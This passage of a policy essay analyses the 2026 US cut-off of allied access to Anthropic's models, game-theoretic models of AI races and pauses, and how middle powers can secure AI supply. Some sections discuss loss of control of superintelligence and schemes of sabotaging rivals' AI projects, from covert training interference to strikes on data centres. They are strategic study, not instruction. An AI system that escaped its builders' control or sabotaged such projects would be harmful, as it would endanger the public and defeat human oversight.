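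NATO's leaders met in Ankara a week later, on 7 and 8 July. Just beforehand, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the official programme would barely mention access to AI, although European governments were frustrated about it. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, had been testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt. But the NATO treaty does not cover access to AI, so allies had to seek it from Washington and Anthropic separately.

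### Access since the summer

Britain lost some of its privileged position on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute for testing, although similar American bodies had received it. This was the first time the company had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the Financial Times. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American firms. Anthropic gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether Washington was involved. OpenAI had let the institute test its most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, only a week earlier.

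The main new export rule came in November and concerns chips. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls said the rule was meant to stop restricted countries from using advanced American chips through data centres elsewhere (BIS, 2026). Foreign data centres now need a licence for such chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. This is more conventional than the June order because the licence applies to shipped hardware.

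The November rule does affect some allies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned companies. Thailand and Brazil are both parties to defence treaties with the United States. The stated reason is the risk that chips will end up in China, but a Thai company now faces a barrier that an American competitor in Thailand may avoid.

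Commerce does not appear to have published any rule by early December guaranteeing allies access to frontier models or setting out when it would cut them off again. Anthropic offers its latest restricted model only to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Commerce lifted the June controls, so Reiners's October claim that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 talks is too strong as a description of the formal rules. It is closer to the truth about informal influence over releases.

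### Access can disappear overnight

Many allied officials took the cut-off as proof that Washington can end their access to American AI whenever it likes. The case supports them only on Washington's ability to do so, since three protections an ally might have relied on failed within hours.

Allies lost access even though the law, cooperation and Anthropic's commercial interests all seemed to favour keeping it. For 17 years, the Commerce Department's published opinions had treated remote use as outside its control, but a private letter was enough to set them aside. Britain had helped to test Fable's safeguards and still lost the model on the same evening as everyone else. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, a recent valuation of $965 billion and plans to sell shares to the public. It thought the order was wrong but complied immediately. Private ownership had seemed one of the more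 hopeful differences between AI and the atomic bomb, but in June it left allies with a sympathetic supplier but no more access. It may have helped to shorten the cut-off, because Anthropic's staff negotiated with officials almost daily.

The case is weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were three days old, so hardly any hospital or ministry could have depended on them yet, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models or use OpenAI's. Losing a model that had run a country's tax office or power grid for two years would be far more serious, as would losing every American model at once.

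### Why the case is weak evidence about domination

Reiners thinks European fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown. On this view, the administration reacted hastily to a reported security flaw with the only tool it had, and a government that wanted to coerce its allies would have better ways than ordering some of its most valuable companies to stop serving customers.

Most of the details suggest that the order was meant to improve Anthropic's safeguards rather than to put pressure on allies. The Commerce Department made its demands to Anthropic and ended the controls after the company improved its safeguards. The order applied to allies and rivals alike and ended up cutting off Americans too, which would make it a strange way to pressure Germany or Japan.

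Some observers suspected that the order was further punishment for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. In either case, the order was not aimed at allies. That is somewhat reassuring for an ally that fears domination, but an ally that needs a dependable supply could still lose access again because of a dispute in which it has no part.

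Reiners is less convincing in calling export controls the only available tool. Two weeks later, officials persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 by asking. A request might not have worked with Anthropic, given its bad relations with the administration, but the administration could also have exempted allied governments from the start. Its failure to do so suggests that their access was a low priority, as does the fact that American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. This is modest evidence that allies' fear of exclusion is justified.

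A rough calculation shows why the cut-off should only slightly change an ally's estimate of American intentions. Suppose an ally had thought there was a 10% chance that the American government was willing to use AI to coerce its friends. If a government with such intentions had a 60% chance of reacting to the Amazon report as the American government did, and a government without them had a 50% chance, the ally should raise its estimate to about 12%. An American offer to restore access in return for a change in European law would have been much stronger evidence of coercive intentions. If a coercive government had a 20% chance of making such an offer and a benign one had a 1% chance, the estimate would rise from 10% to 69%.

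The quick reversal is not strong evidence of good intentions either. American AI companies need foreign customers, and Washington wants allies to build on American technology instead of Chinese. These were reasons to restore access in June 2026, but they could become much weaker if the United States gained a decisive advantage.

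## How distrust between allies can feed a race

The June 2026 cut-off gave American allies a reason to want AI that Washington could not switch off. Whether wanting such AI adds to a race depends partly on what each government expects the others to do. Most game theory on the subject is about the United States and China, but the same models also show what changes when the other side is an ally.

### Two kinds of dilemma

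Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of two countries that can each build nuclear weapons at a cost of 1. A country that builds them alone can take 2 from the other, for a net gain of 1. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. Each country is better off building, since it gains 1 instead of nothing if the other doesn't build, and loses 1 instead of 2 if the other does. Both therefore build and lose 1, when they would have lost nothing if neither had built.

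In a trust dilemma, racing is the better choice only if the other side races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for a rabbit if they doubt that the others will help. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, but both sides prefer mutual restraint. To reach it, they mainly need good evidence that the other side will hold back, whereas states in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties strong enough to make racing the worse choice.

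Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start by assuming, as advocates of racing usually do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, a race invites a preventive attack by the losing side. A system able to overpower every army could also overpower the state that built it, and progress fast enough to produce such a lead would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the state could control it, the few people in charge of it could override their own country's courts and elections. A state would therefore be worse off racing alone than if both sides held back.

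This depends on how likely the dangers are, and the LessWrong post calculates a tipping point. Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe system, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, and *p* the chance that a new superintelligence causes one. If nobody builds it, each side gets 0. Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when *p* is above the tipping point, *W*/(*W* + *L*). That is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal. Below the tipping point the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a trust dilemma. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about which game they are in, because one thinks a catastrophe would be worse relative to winning.

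### How much trust restraint requires

In a trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. Four payoffs determine how confident it has to be:

- *R* if both hold back
- *T* if it races alone
- *D* if both race
- *S* if it holds back and is left behind

Let *q* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth *qR* + (1 − *q*)*S* on average, and racing is worth *qT* + (1 − *q*)*D*. Holding back is at least as good when *q*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *q*)(*D* − *S*), which rearranges to:

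*q* ≥ (*D* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*D* − *S*))

The numerator is what a state loses by holding back when the other races. The denominator adds what it loses by racing when the other would have held back. Suppose, for illustration, that *R* = 10, *T* = 7 and *D* = 2, and that only the harm of being left behind varies.

| If the other state wins | *S* | Trust required |
|---|---|---|
| It treats the loser almost as a partner | 1.5 | 14% |
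| It ignores the loser's interests | 0 | 40% |
| It dominates the loser | −8 | 77% |

An ally that expects to be treated well if the other wins the race can hold back even if it thinks the other will probably race. An ally that fears domination needs to be more than three-quarters sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

A government that doubts an ally's kindness will probably also doubt its promise to hold back. Suppose a government starts with *S* = 0 and a 60% expectation of restraint, well above the required 40%. After a serious quarrel, it lowers *S* to −3 and its expectation to 50%. It now needs 62.5% to hold back, so it races. Neither change alone would have much affected the alliance's formal promises, and the technology has not changed.

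Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about how much trust is needed. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0, so a state does better to hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, which contradicts their text and is presumably a slip.) They conclude that checks on an agreement could be enough even if they were far from perfect. But if being left behind were worth −8 instead of 0, the state would need to see more than a 53% chance. The required trust is low partly because they assume that being left behind is only slightly worse than mutual racing.

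They also describe how fear of a rival can outweigh fear of catastrophe. In their example, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will build. If China were replaced by a friend with the same 10% chance of losing control, but whose victory would be only a tenth as bad, the expected harm from waiting would be 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4% of a catastrophe. This is less than the 10% risk of building, so the United States would wait.

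### Friendship does not always favour restraint

The risk that racing leads to war mostly disappears between allies. France and the United States would not bomb each other's data centres to stop a training run. Racing alone is therefore less dangerous when only allies are watching, which raises *T*. With *T* = 9 instead of 7 and *S* = 0, the required trust rises from 40% to 67%. If confidence in the ally's kindness also raises *S* to 1.5, the required trust falls to 33%. Friendship makes both losing a race and starting one safer, so its effect on the required trust depends on which change is larger. In practice, China and Russia would be watching too, so some risk of war would remain.

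How much the winner shares also matters. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race to AI that can do most human intellectual work. They assume that one of two countries will certainly build it, and that each can develop it at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The first country to succeed receives *A*, the other receives *B*, and acceleration by either harms both by *c*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x* of coming first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when:

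(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while the other does not. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, this gain is 1.6. If the harm from accelerating is 1, both countries accelerate. But if the winner shares enough to raise *B* to 8, the gain falls to 0.4, and restraint becomes stable as long as each expects it of the other. A leading ally could therefore weaken its partners' motive to race by sharing the benefits of AI, but only if they believed beforehand that it would, which is the commitment problem again.

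A many-round version of this model adds the profits countries earn from AI along the way. Restraint is easier to sustain if these profits are higher at the normal pace and the final breakthrough still seems distant. Allies that buy each other's chips and software have more of this income to protect than rivals do. But that income matters less as the breakthrough approaches, when restraint would be most useful.

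### Hostility, safety and what each side knows

States can also race by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams. Each team has a skill level drawn at random from the same range and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

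The model has an "enmity" setting for how much the teams mind losing to one another. It ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for another to succeed, to 1, where another team's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Cutting safety slightly makes a team a little more likely to win, but also a little more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The higher the enmity, the more of that risk a team accepts.

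The next table uses their formulas for two teams, with a skill range as wide as the safety range. It shows the chance of disaster when teams know nobody's skill, only their own, or everyone's.

| Enmity | Know nobody's skill | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

Disaster becomes less likely as enmity falls, and this is the main argument that trust between allies also makes AI safer. Armstrong and colleagues write that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs" and suggest sharing discoveries or merging projects.

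More surprisingly, they find that the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their competitors' skill. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and one that sees a competitor close behind has a reason to hurry. Governments can hardly stay ignorant now, since companies publish test scores for their models and know their own strength well. The practical comparison is therefore between the last two columns, where openness helps teams that are not bitter enemies. At an enmity of 0.5, publishing everyone's skill reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. Allies may therefore gain from showing each other their progress where bitter enemies would not. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

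The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend heavily on how much speed a team gains by cutting safety and because the model treats all teams as equally hostile to one another. An American company and a British institute, for example, would not be as hostile to each other as either would be to a Chinese ministry.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a selfish state would agree to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. Their "winner's advantage" ranges from 0, where losing is as good as winning if there is no catastrophe, to 1, where the winner takes everything.

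For two equally capable states with a winner's advantage of 1 and fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three outcomes:

- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause. This is a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

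The first limit falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 0.7. If the advantage is 0.3, a mutual pause is stable however little harm a catastrophe would do. The advantage might be that low between two countries that expected to share most of the benefits, and good relations between allies would help most in that case.

The incentives change when one state is ahead. Suppose its lead gives it an 88% chance of winning if both pause. The leader has no reason to break a mutual pause, since it would probably win anyway. If the winner's advantage is 1, the follower joins the pause only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the advantage is 0.3, the threshold falls to about 0.4 times. In this model, a weaker state that fears the leader is harder to persuade to pause, because a pause preserves the leader's position.

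Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These show concern, but founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead. Progress that makes AI more frightening can also make winning look more valuable and more achievable, and both of these make a pause harder in their model. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology halves the first limit, from 1.6 to about 0.8, so governments may be most willing to pause while they still doubt that superintelligence is possible.

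The model also has only two states, each of which chooses once, and the race ends when one of them wins. In practice, a pause between the United States and China would also depend on allies that make chips and host data centres, and that might continue developing AI on their own.

### How allied distrust could speed up a race

#### Rival programmes

The most direct route is for allies to build their own frontier models. In an interview with Reed, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment proposes that allied democracies do this together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. The annual cost of $125 billion is less than a fifth of the $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the largest American technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026. A group of rich countries could afford this, although their models might still trail the leading ones.

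A serious third programme could make the race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third equally capable team at an enmity of 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53% when every team's skill is public. But the leader's precautions in that case depend only on how close the second team is. An allied programme would hardly affect those precautions if it stayed well behind both the United States and China, but it would if it caught up with whichever country was second. Pooling the work in one allied project would at least be safer than running several competing national ones.

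#### Refusing to slow down together

An ally that expects bad treatment from the United States has reason to reject a joint slowdown, as the follower does in the moratorium model. A pause would leave it permanently behind, with only Washington's promise not to use its lead against it. Washington might suspect that an ally wanted a pause in order to catch up. Both could support restraint in principle but object to every specific date and limit.

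Distrust between allies matters even when one of them has no frontier model. If American companies agreed to limit large training runs, they could move the work to an allied country that had not joined the agreement. A government that had recently lost access to American AI might welcome the investment and the leverage. American negotiators would then struggle to assure China that the whole alliance was observing the limits.

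#### Secrecy about safety

Distrust can also stop allies from sharing what they learn about controlling AI. A test that shows a dangerous weakness may also show how capable the model is, so a company or government that fears competition has a reason to keep the result private. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, for reasons Anthropic never explained. If releasing models without such tests became normal, British officials would know less about the systems their country depends on, and Anthropic would lose a capable outside tester.

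A state that cannot see a partner's safety work loses useful information, and it may also assume that the partner is cutting corners and feel free to do the same. Allies also lose less by sharing safety methods than by sharing most other information. If the United States is likely to win anyway, its allies are better off if it wins with a safe system. If an ally unexpectedly gets ahead, the United States is better off if that ally's system is safe.

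#### Pointing to China

When allies ask the United States for restraint, Americans usually reply that China would race anyway. Roussel and colleagues quote a version of this argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a one-sided pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". How much the argument persuades an ally depends on how that ally ranks American victory, Chinese victory and mutual restraint. Most allied governments would prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, but the argument does not show that either is better than mutual restraint.

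Describing AI development as a race may help to create one. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI project modeled on the wartime Manhattan Project. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, recounts that the journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence cited in the commission's report that China's government was seeking a decisive advantage through such a project. Mateusz concluded in early 2025 that China's leaders mostly wanted particular applications of AI, and that an American project could prompt them to start their own. Chinese intentions may have changed since then.

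Allies that fear abandonment find this reply harder to resist, and their governments may endorse a race that they privately consider reckless. Mateusz notes that an American bid for dominance could provoke allies as well as rivals, but the allies with the most to fear from both Washington and Beijing may be the least willing to say so.

Some proposals try to compete with China without building faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build more AI infrastructure so that authoritarian states do not shape the technology, but say they aim to increase the democratic share without speeding up construction overall. That would require someone else to build less. If allies added data centres to those already planned in the United States and China, the total would rise.

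### Would sabotage deter an ally?

A state that cannot win a race might threaten to wreck the leader's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would not bid for dominance because they would expect rivals to disable their AI before it was ready. Rivals could escalate from spying to covert interference with training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes.

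They think this is already the situation between the superpowers. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments make clear which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection to distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary AI services. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that this arrangement, unlike a race, would slow everyone down. But if data centres became hard to sabotage covertly, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

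A standoff in which each side threatens to disrupt the other's AI work is poorly suited to allies. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it. Some allied intelligence services might manage both against an American company. But Japan or Germany would risk losing the protection of American troops if it attacked, so Washington would have good reason to doubt the threat. Even making the threat could damage an alliance. South Korea would be unlikely to remain an ally if it announced which American data centres it was prepared to disable.

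A secret attack would avoid the announcement, but American investigators who found a ruined training run would probably suspect China first. Mistaken retaliation could then start the war that the alliance exists to prevent. If they traced the attack to an ally, the United States would have a strong reason to share less with all its allies.

The United States has little need to sabotage its allies because it can refuse export licences for chips, withhold intelligence or threaten to withdraw protection, as it did to stop the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes. These measures are safer than sabotage, but they also confirm an ally's reasons for wanting independence.

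Allies might still benefit from a standoff between the superpowers. If fear of Chinese sabotage kept the United States from seeking a decisive advantage, Japan and Germany would be protected from American dominance too, without having to threaten anyone. But they would be in the awkward position of helping to defend American data centres against attack when the threat of attack was restraining the United States. They could also be drawn into a war if the standoff broke down.

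Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a joint off-switch, which several states would control together. Among allies this is more natural than sabotage, because the leading ally would agree to it openly. But persuading the leader to accept it would be difficult, because it would limit the leader's own power.

### Most allies cannot race

The main objection to the claim that distrust feeds a race is that a country that distrusts its allies still cannot race without the means, and most allies have very little AI compute. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, over five times the share in the whole European Union.

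The trust formula supports this objection. For a state with few chips, joining a race is barely better than being left behind, so *D* is close to *S*. With *R* = 10, *T* = 7, *S* = 0 and *D* = 0.3, it should race only if it thinks there is less than a 9% chance that the other will hold back. Even then, it would gain almost nothing by racing, so it has better uses for its money even if its distrust is intense.

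oiip's *The Great AI Game*, an analysis from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes the competition as "not one race but two". The United States and China compete for dominance, while other countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models. On this view a worried ally would look for several suppliers, or adapt models that others have published, and would leave the race itself alone. This is probably the best description of what most allies will do over the next few years, since new data centres take years to build and a pooled programme would first need governments to agree on who pays and who controls it.

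Even a country without its own models can affect how fast others develop AI. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply equipment, chips or materials that the American AI effort needs. Forethought suggests that middle powers could threaten to sell these to China instead if the United States denied them its best AI, though it admits that the idea is far outside what governments would consider today. Carrying out the threat would give China some of the compute it lacks and narrow the American lead.

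The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows why that could be dangerous. When each team knows the other's skill and enmity between them is at its maximum, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, so if the lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. The threat alone might persuade Washington to hurry, or to move chip production to the United States so that its allies could never act on the threat. Either response would leave those allies with less influence.

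## How weaker allies can secure access to AI

Most weaker allies cannot win a race to superintelligence, but their companies, hospitals and armed forces still need good AI. A government that fears another cut-off can try to make one too damaging to the United States, build enough AI of its own to get through one, or find another supplier. It can also accept what the United States already offers and hope that the supply continues.

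### What the United States offers

The main American offer is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), the United States and six partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by the following August. One practical benefit for members is a planned "Pax Pass" that would speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama, according to The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. But Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the initiative non-binding and too centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada.

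The EU signed on 23 June, eleven days after the American cut-off. Reiners reports that France had objected until it received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines. The EU therefore kept some freedom over what it sells to others. It did not get the guaranteed access to American chips and models that it wanted, so the United States could still refuse to sell to it.

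The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) nevertheless presented such cooperation as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". But two weeks later, in its cybersecurity plan of 7 July, the Commission acknowledged that opaque processes often determine who can get frontier AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*.

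On the day the EU signed, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, published *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), a case against separate national AI systems. He imagines forty governments that each pay for their own cloud services and AI model. Each would spend billions duplicating the others' work, for a market too small to support it, while American firms moved on to something new. Helberg would rather have each country contribute what it does best and buy the rest from partners it trusts. His example is 5G mobile networks, where American companies bought the equipment from allies and concentrated on the cloud services and software that run on top of it.

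Helberg is right that forty national copies of last year's model would waste a lot of money. But the 5G example does not help a weaker ally much, because the United States was buying from far weaker countries that could hardly have used the equipment to coerce it. Helberg also predicts that American firms "will stand alone at the frontier" and keep the profits. Worried allies expect roughly the same. He offers no guarantee of access and, as Reiners points out, does not discuss why Europeans want more independence.

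### Making a cut-off too costly

An ally can protect its access to AI by supplying something the United States would struggle to do without. Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (July 2025) that what an ally needs depends on how American officials come to see AI. If they treat it mainly as a weapon, they will share the best models only with a trusted circle. An ally would then have to be so deeply involved in American supply chains that excluding it would be too damaging, and secure enough to keep chips and model weights from leaking. If they treat AI more like oil, an ally mainly needs to earn enough to buy it.

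In his interview with Reed for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Leicht described a division of labour in which the United States and its allies each do what they are good at. Allies would build data centres quickly and offer them to American AI companies, and in return they could buy any model on sale in the United States. Leicht prefers contracts with companies to a treaty with Washington, because a company with a large investment in Europe would lobby against cutting off European access.

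The events of June support only part of this, because Anthropic opposed the American order but complied at once. A contract with a company cannot override an export order, though it could give the company more reason to try to get the order lifted.

Leicht's later essay, "Alliance Engine", extends the bargain to manufacturing. American laboratories would supply models in exchange for European manufacturers' industrial data and expertise. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, quotes Leicht as expecting allies to "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return". Even a highly capable AI needs someone to test its medicines and build its robots. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax their rules on industrial data, and each side would then depend too much on the other to take more than its share.

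The first stage of Forethought's May 2026 plan is similar. Allies would insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and on comparable access for their armed forces. Besides hosting data centres, they would buy shares in AI companies in return for guarantees, support American foreign policy, and use frontier AI so widely that suppliers would lose a lot of revenue by cutting them off. This last measure is risky because a country with American AI in every hospital would probably suffer much more from a cut-off than the company that lost the contract.

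Forethought also explains why access alone might keep allies prosperous. AI creates economic value only when combined with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies kept 20% of the gains and 70% of the rest arose in other countries, those countries would receive 56% of the total (0.8 × 0.7). They would receive 12% if the companies kept 70% and only 40% of the rest arose abroad. Competition between several AI companies would help allies by keeping prices down.

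#### Does integration deepen dependence?

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, expects this bargain to leave Europe more dependent. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that bargaining power comes from having alternatives. A manufacturer that has built one company's model into its production, and runs it on the cloud service that comes with it, cannot easily switch. The model would also have taken in the manufacturer's trade secrets, prices, margins and customer contracts. The supplier could then demand better terms, and Caffarra doubts that any contract would prevent this for long.

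Caffarra cites the consumer internet as a precedent. European businesses expected fair treatment from American platforms because search engines need websites and app stores need apps. But there were two big app stores and two million apps, so no single developer mattered much to either store.

The comparison suits ordinary manufacturers, because thousands of them would be dealing with a handful of AI companies, but not the Dutch company ASML, which has no competitor for its most advanced machines. Mutual dependence is therefore a much better strategy for the Netherlands than for a country whose main asset is factory data, unless that country's firms can negotiate together and remain able to switch models.

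Allies could also combine their assets. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* reports that Judith Dada outlined such a coalition in *The Economist* after the June cut-off. It would bring together Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Washington would find a coalition harder to punish than any one member. But Washington could offer Japan or Britain a better, separate deal, and either might accept.

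#### How long the leverage would last

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) sorts possible futures by how fast AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. Controlling a bottleneck in the supply chain helps a weaker ally in almost all of these futures. It helps most when progress is fast and the gap is large, because the United States then has both the motive and the ability to restrict access.

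But fast progress could also make the bottleneck easier to replace. Suppose losing an allied component would at first cost American industry $200 billion a year, and the cost would fall steadily to zero as American factories learned to make it. If that took four years, the total cost would be $400 billion. If AI helped the factories do it in one year, the total would be only $100 billion, and the ally's threat to withhold the component would be a quarter as powerful.

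Allies therefore have good reason to ask for things that Washington cannot easily take back, such as chips delivered in advance. Forethought accepts that allies may eventually lose their leverage, and suggests further safeguards for that case, including off-switches on American data centres and AI built to respect other countries' sovereignty.

### Building AI at home or with partners

Many governments call their second option "sovereign AI". Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. It treats some dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable, so it advises countries that want flexibility to build real independence only where they need it most, such as in defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive government services.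 Groups of countries could also buy computing power together and negotiate with suppliers as a bloc, which would make any one of them harder to isolate.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share the cost of large-scale needs such as computing clusters and major training runs, while each country controls how it uses the results. They would focus on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and similar systems, whose buyers may care more about who controls the equipment than about its price. They could not compete with China on price, since it accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

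#### What governments have committed

The table shows some of the largest efforts so far. Most of the figures come from Brookings. The German entry comes from DW's *Germany bets on industrial AI to rival US and China* (2026), and the British one from Chatham House.

| Programme | Money or computing power | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money, intended to attract at least €20 billion from private investors | Tender opened in July 2026; first sites due around mid-2028 |
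| Noetra, Japan | 44 investors; a planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips | Main models due around fiscal years 2028 and 2030 |
| Sovereign AI Foundation Model, South Korea | Public support for competing national groups | Four notable models in the first half of 2026 |
| Industrial AI Cloud, Germany | A data centre in Munich backed by Deutsche Telekom | Opened in February 2026 after six months' work |
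| AI Opportunities Action Plan, Britain | More than £14 billion in promised inward investment | Commitments, mostly to future projects |

These sums are small compared with American spending. The EU's €30 billion is about $35 billion, or 5% of the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. Noetra's cluster would have less than 1% of the 3 million chips that Leicht guesses a competitive frontier model would need, although its chips are newer and faster than the ones in that estimate. Brookings thinks a credible joint effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but that existing European and national sources could plausibly provide only tens of billions.

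Public purchasing could help close the gap. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they spent 1% of that on allied AI, they would spend €20 billion a year, twice the public money for the gigafactories. Firm orders would also give companies a reason to invest before a market existed. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had launch customers and responsibility for delivering aircraft, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American companies.

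#### Cost and delay

Helberg's objection about expensive copies is strongest against a joint frontier model. Leicht expected the $500 billion cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay after June, so it would now be about $600 billion. The project would have no obvious customers and would need American chips and coding assistants to get started. Leicht thinks it probably won't happen. Forethought also advises allies against developing their own frontier AI, because catching up would be so hard.

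Time is also a problem for smaller programmes. If the pace Mozilla measured continues, the length of the tasks that closed models can handle will have grown almost tenfold by the time the first European gigafactories open.

Cost and delay matter less if the aim is only to get through a cut-off. An ally with its own data centres could run an open-weight model, so a cut-off would set it back about three months instead of leaving it without AI. But a country that focuses only on adopting foreign AI quickly would have no fallback in a crisis, as Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out.

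Owning computing power does more to secure a weaker ally's access to AI than training a national model. Noetra will use American chips, so Washington could still refuse to supply or replace them. But chips already in a Japanese data centre would keep working, at least for some years. Brookings suggests that allies stockpile more chips.

South Korea's results suggest that a country can also train useful models on a modest budget. According to its science ministry, the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The Korean models could keep many public services running, though they are not as good as the best American and Chinese systems.

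#### How Washington might respond

Some European plans would favour local suppliers by law. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to the Centre for European Reform, a think tank. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make member states assess the risk that a foreign government could interrupt cloud services their public sector depends on. ICLE's *Europe Should Build AI Leverage, Not an AI Wall* objects that the law could shut out the best American AI in the areas where quality matters most. This is a good objection for cyber defence, where a weaker model could miss an attack. A government could address it by using the best American model while it is available and keeping a European or open-weight one as a backup.

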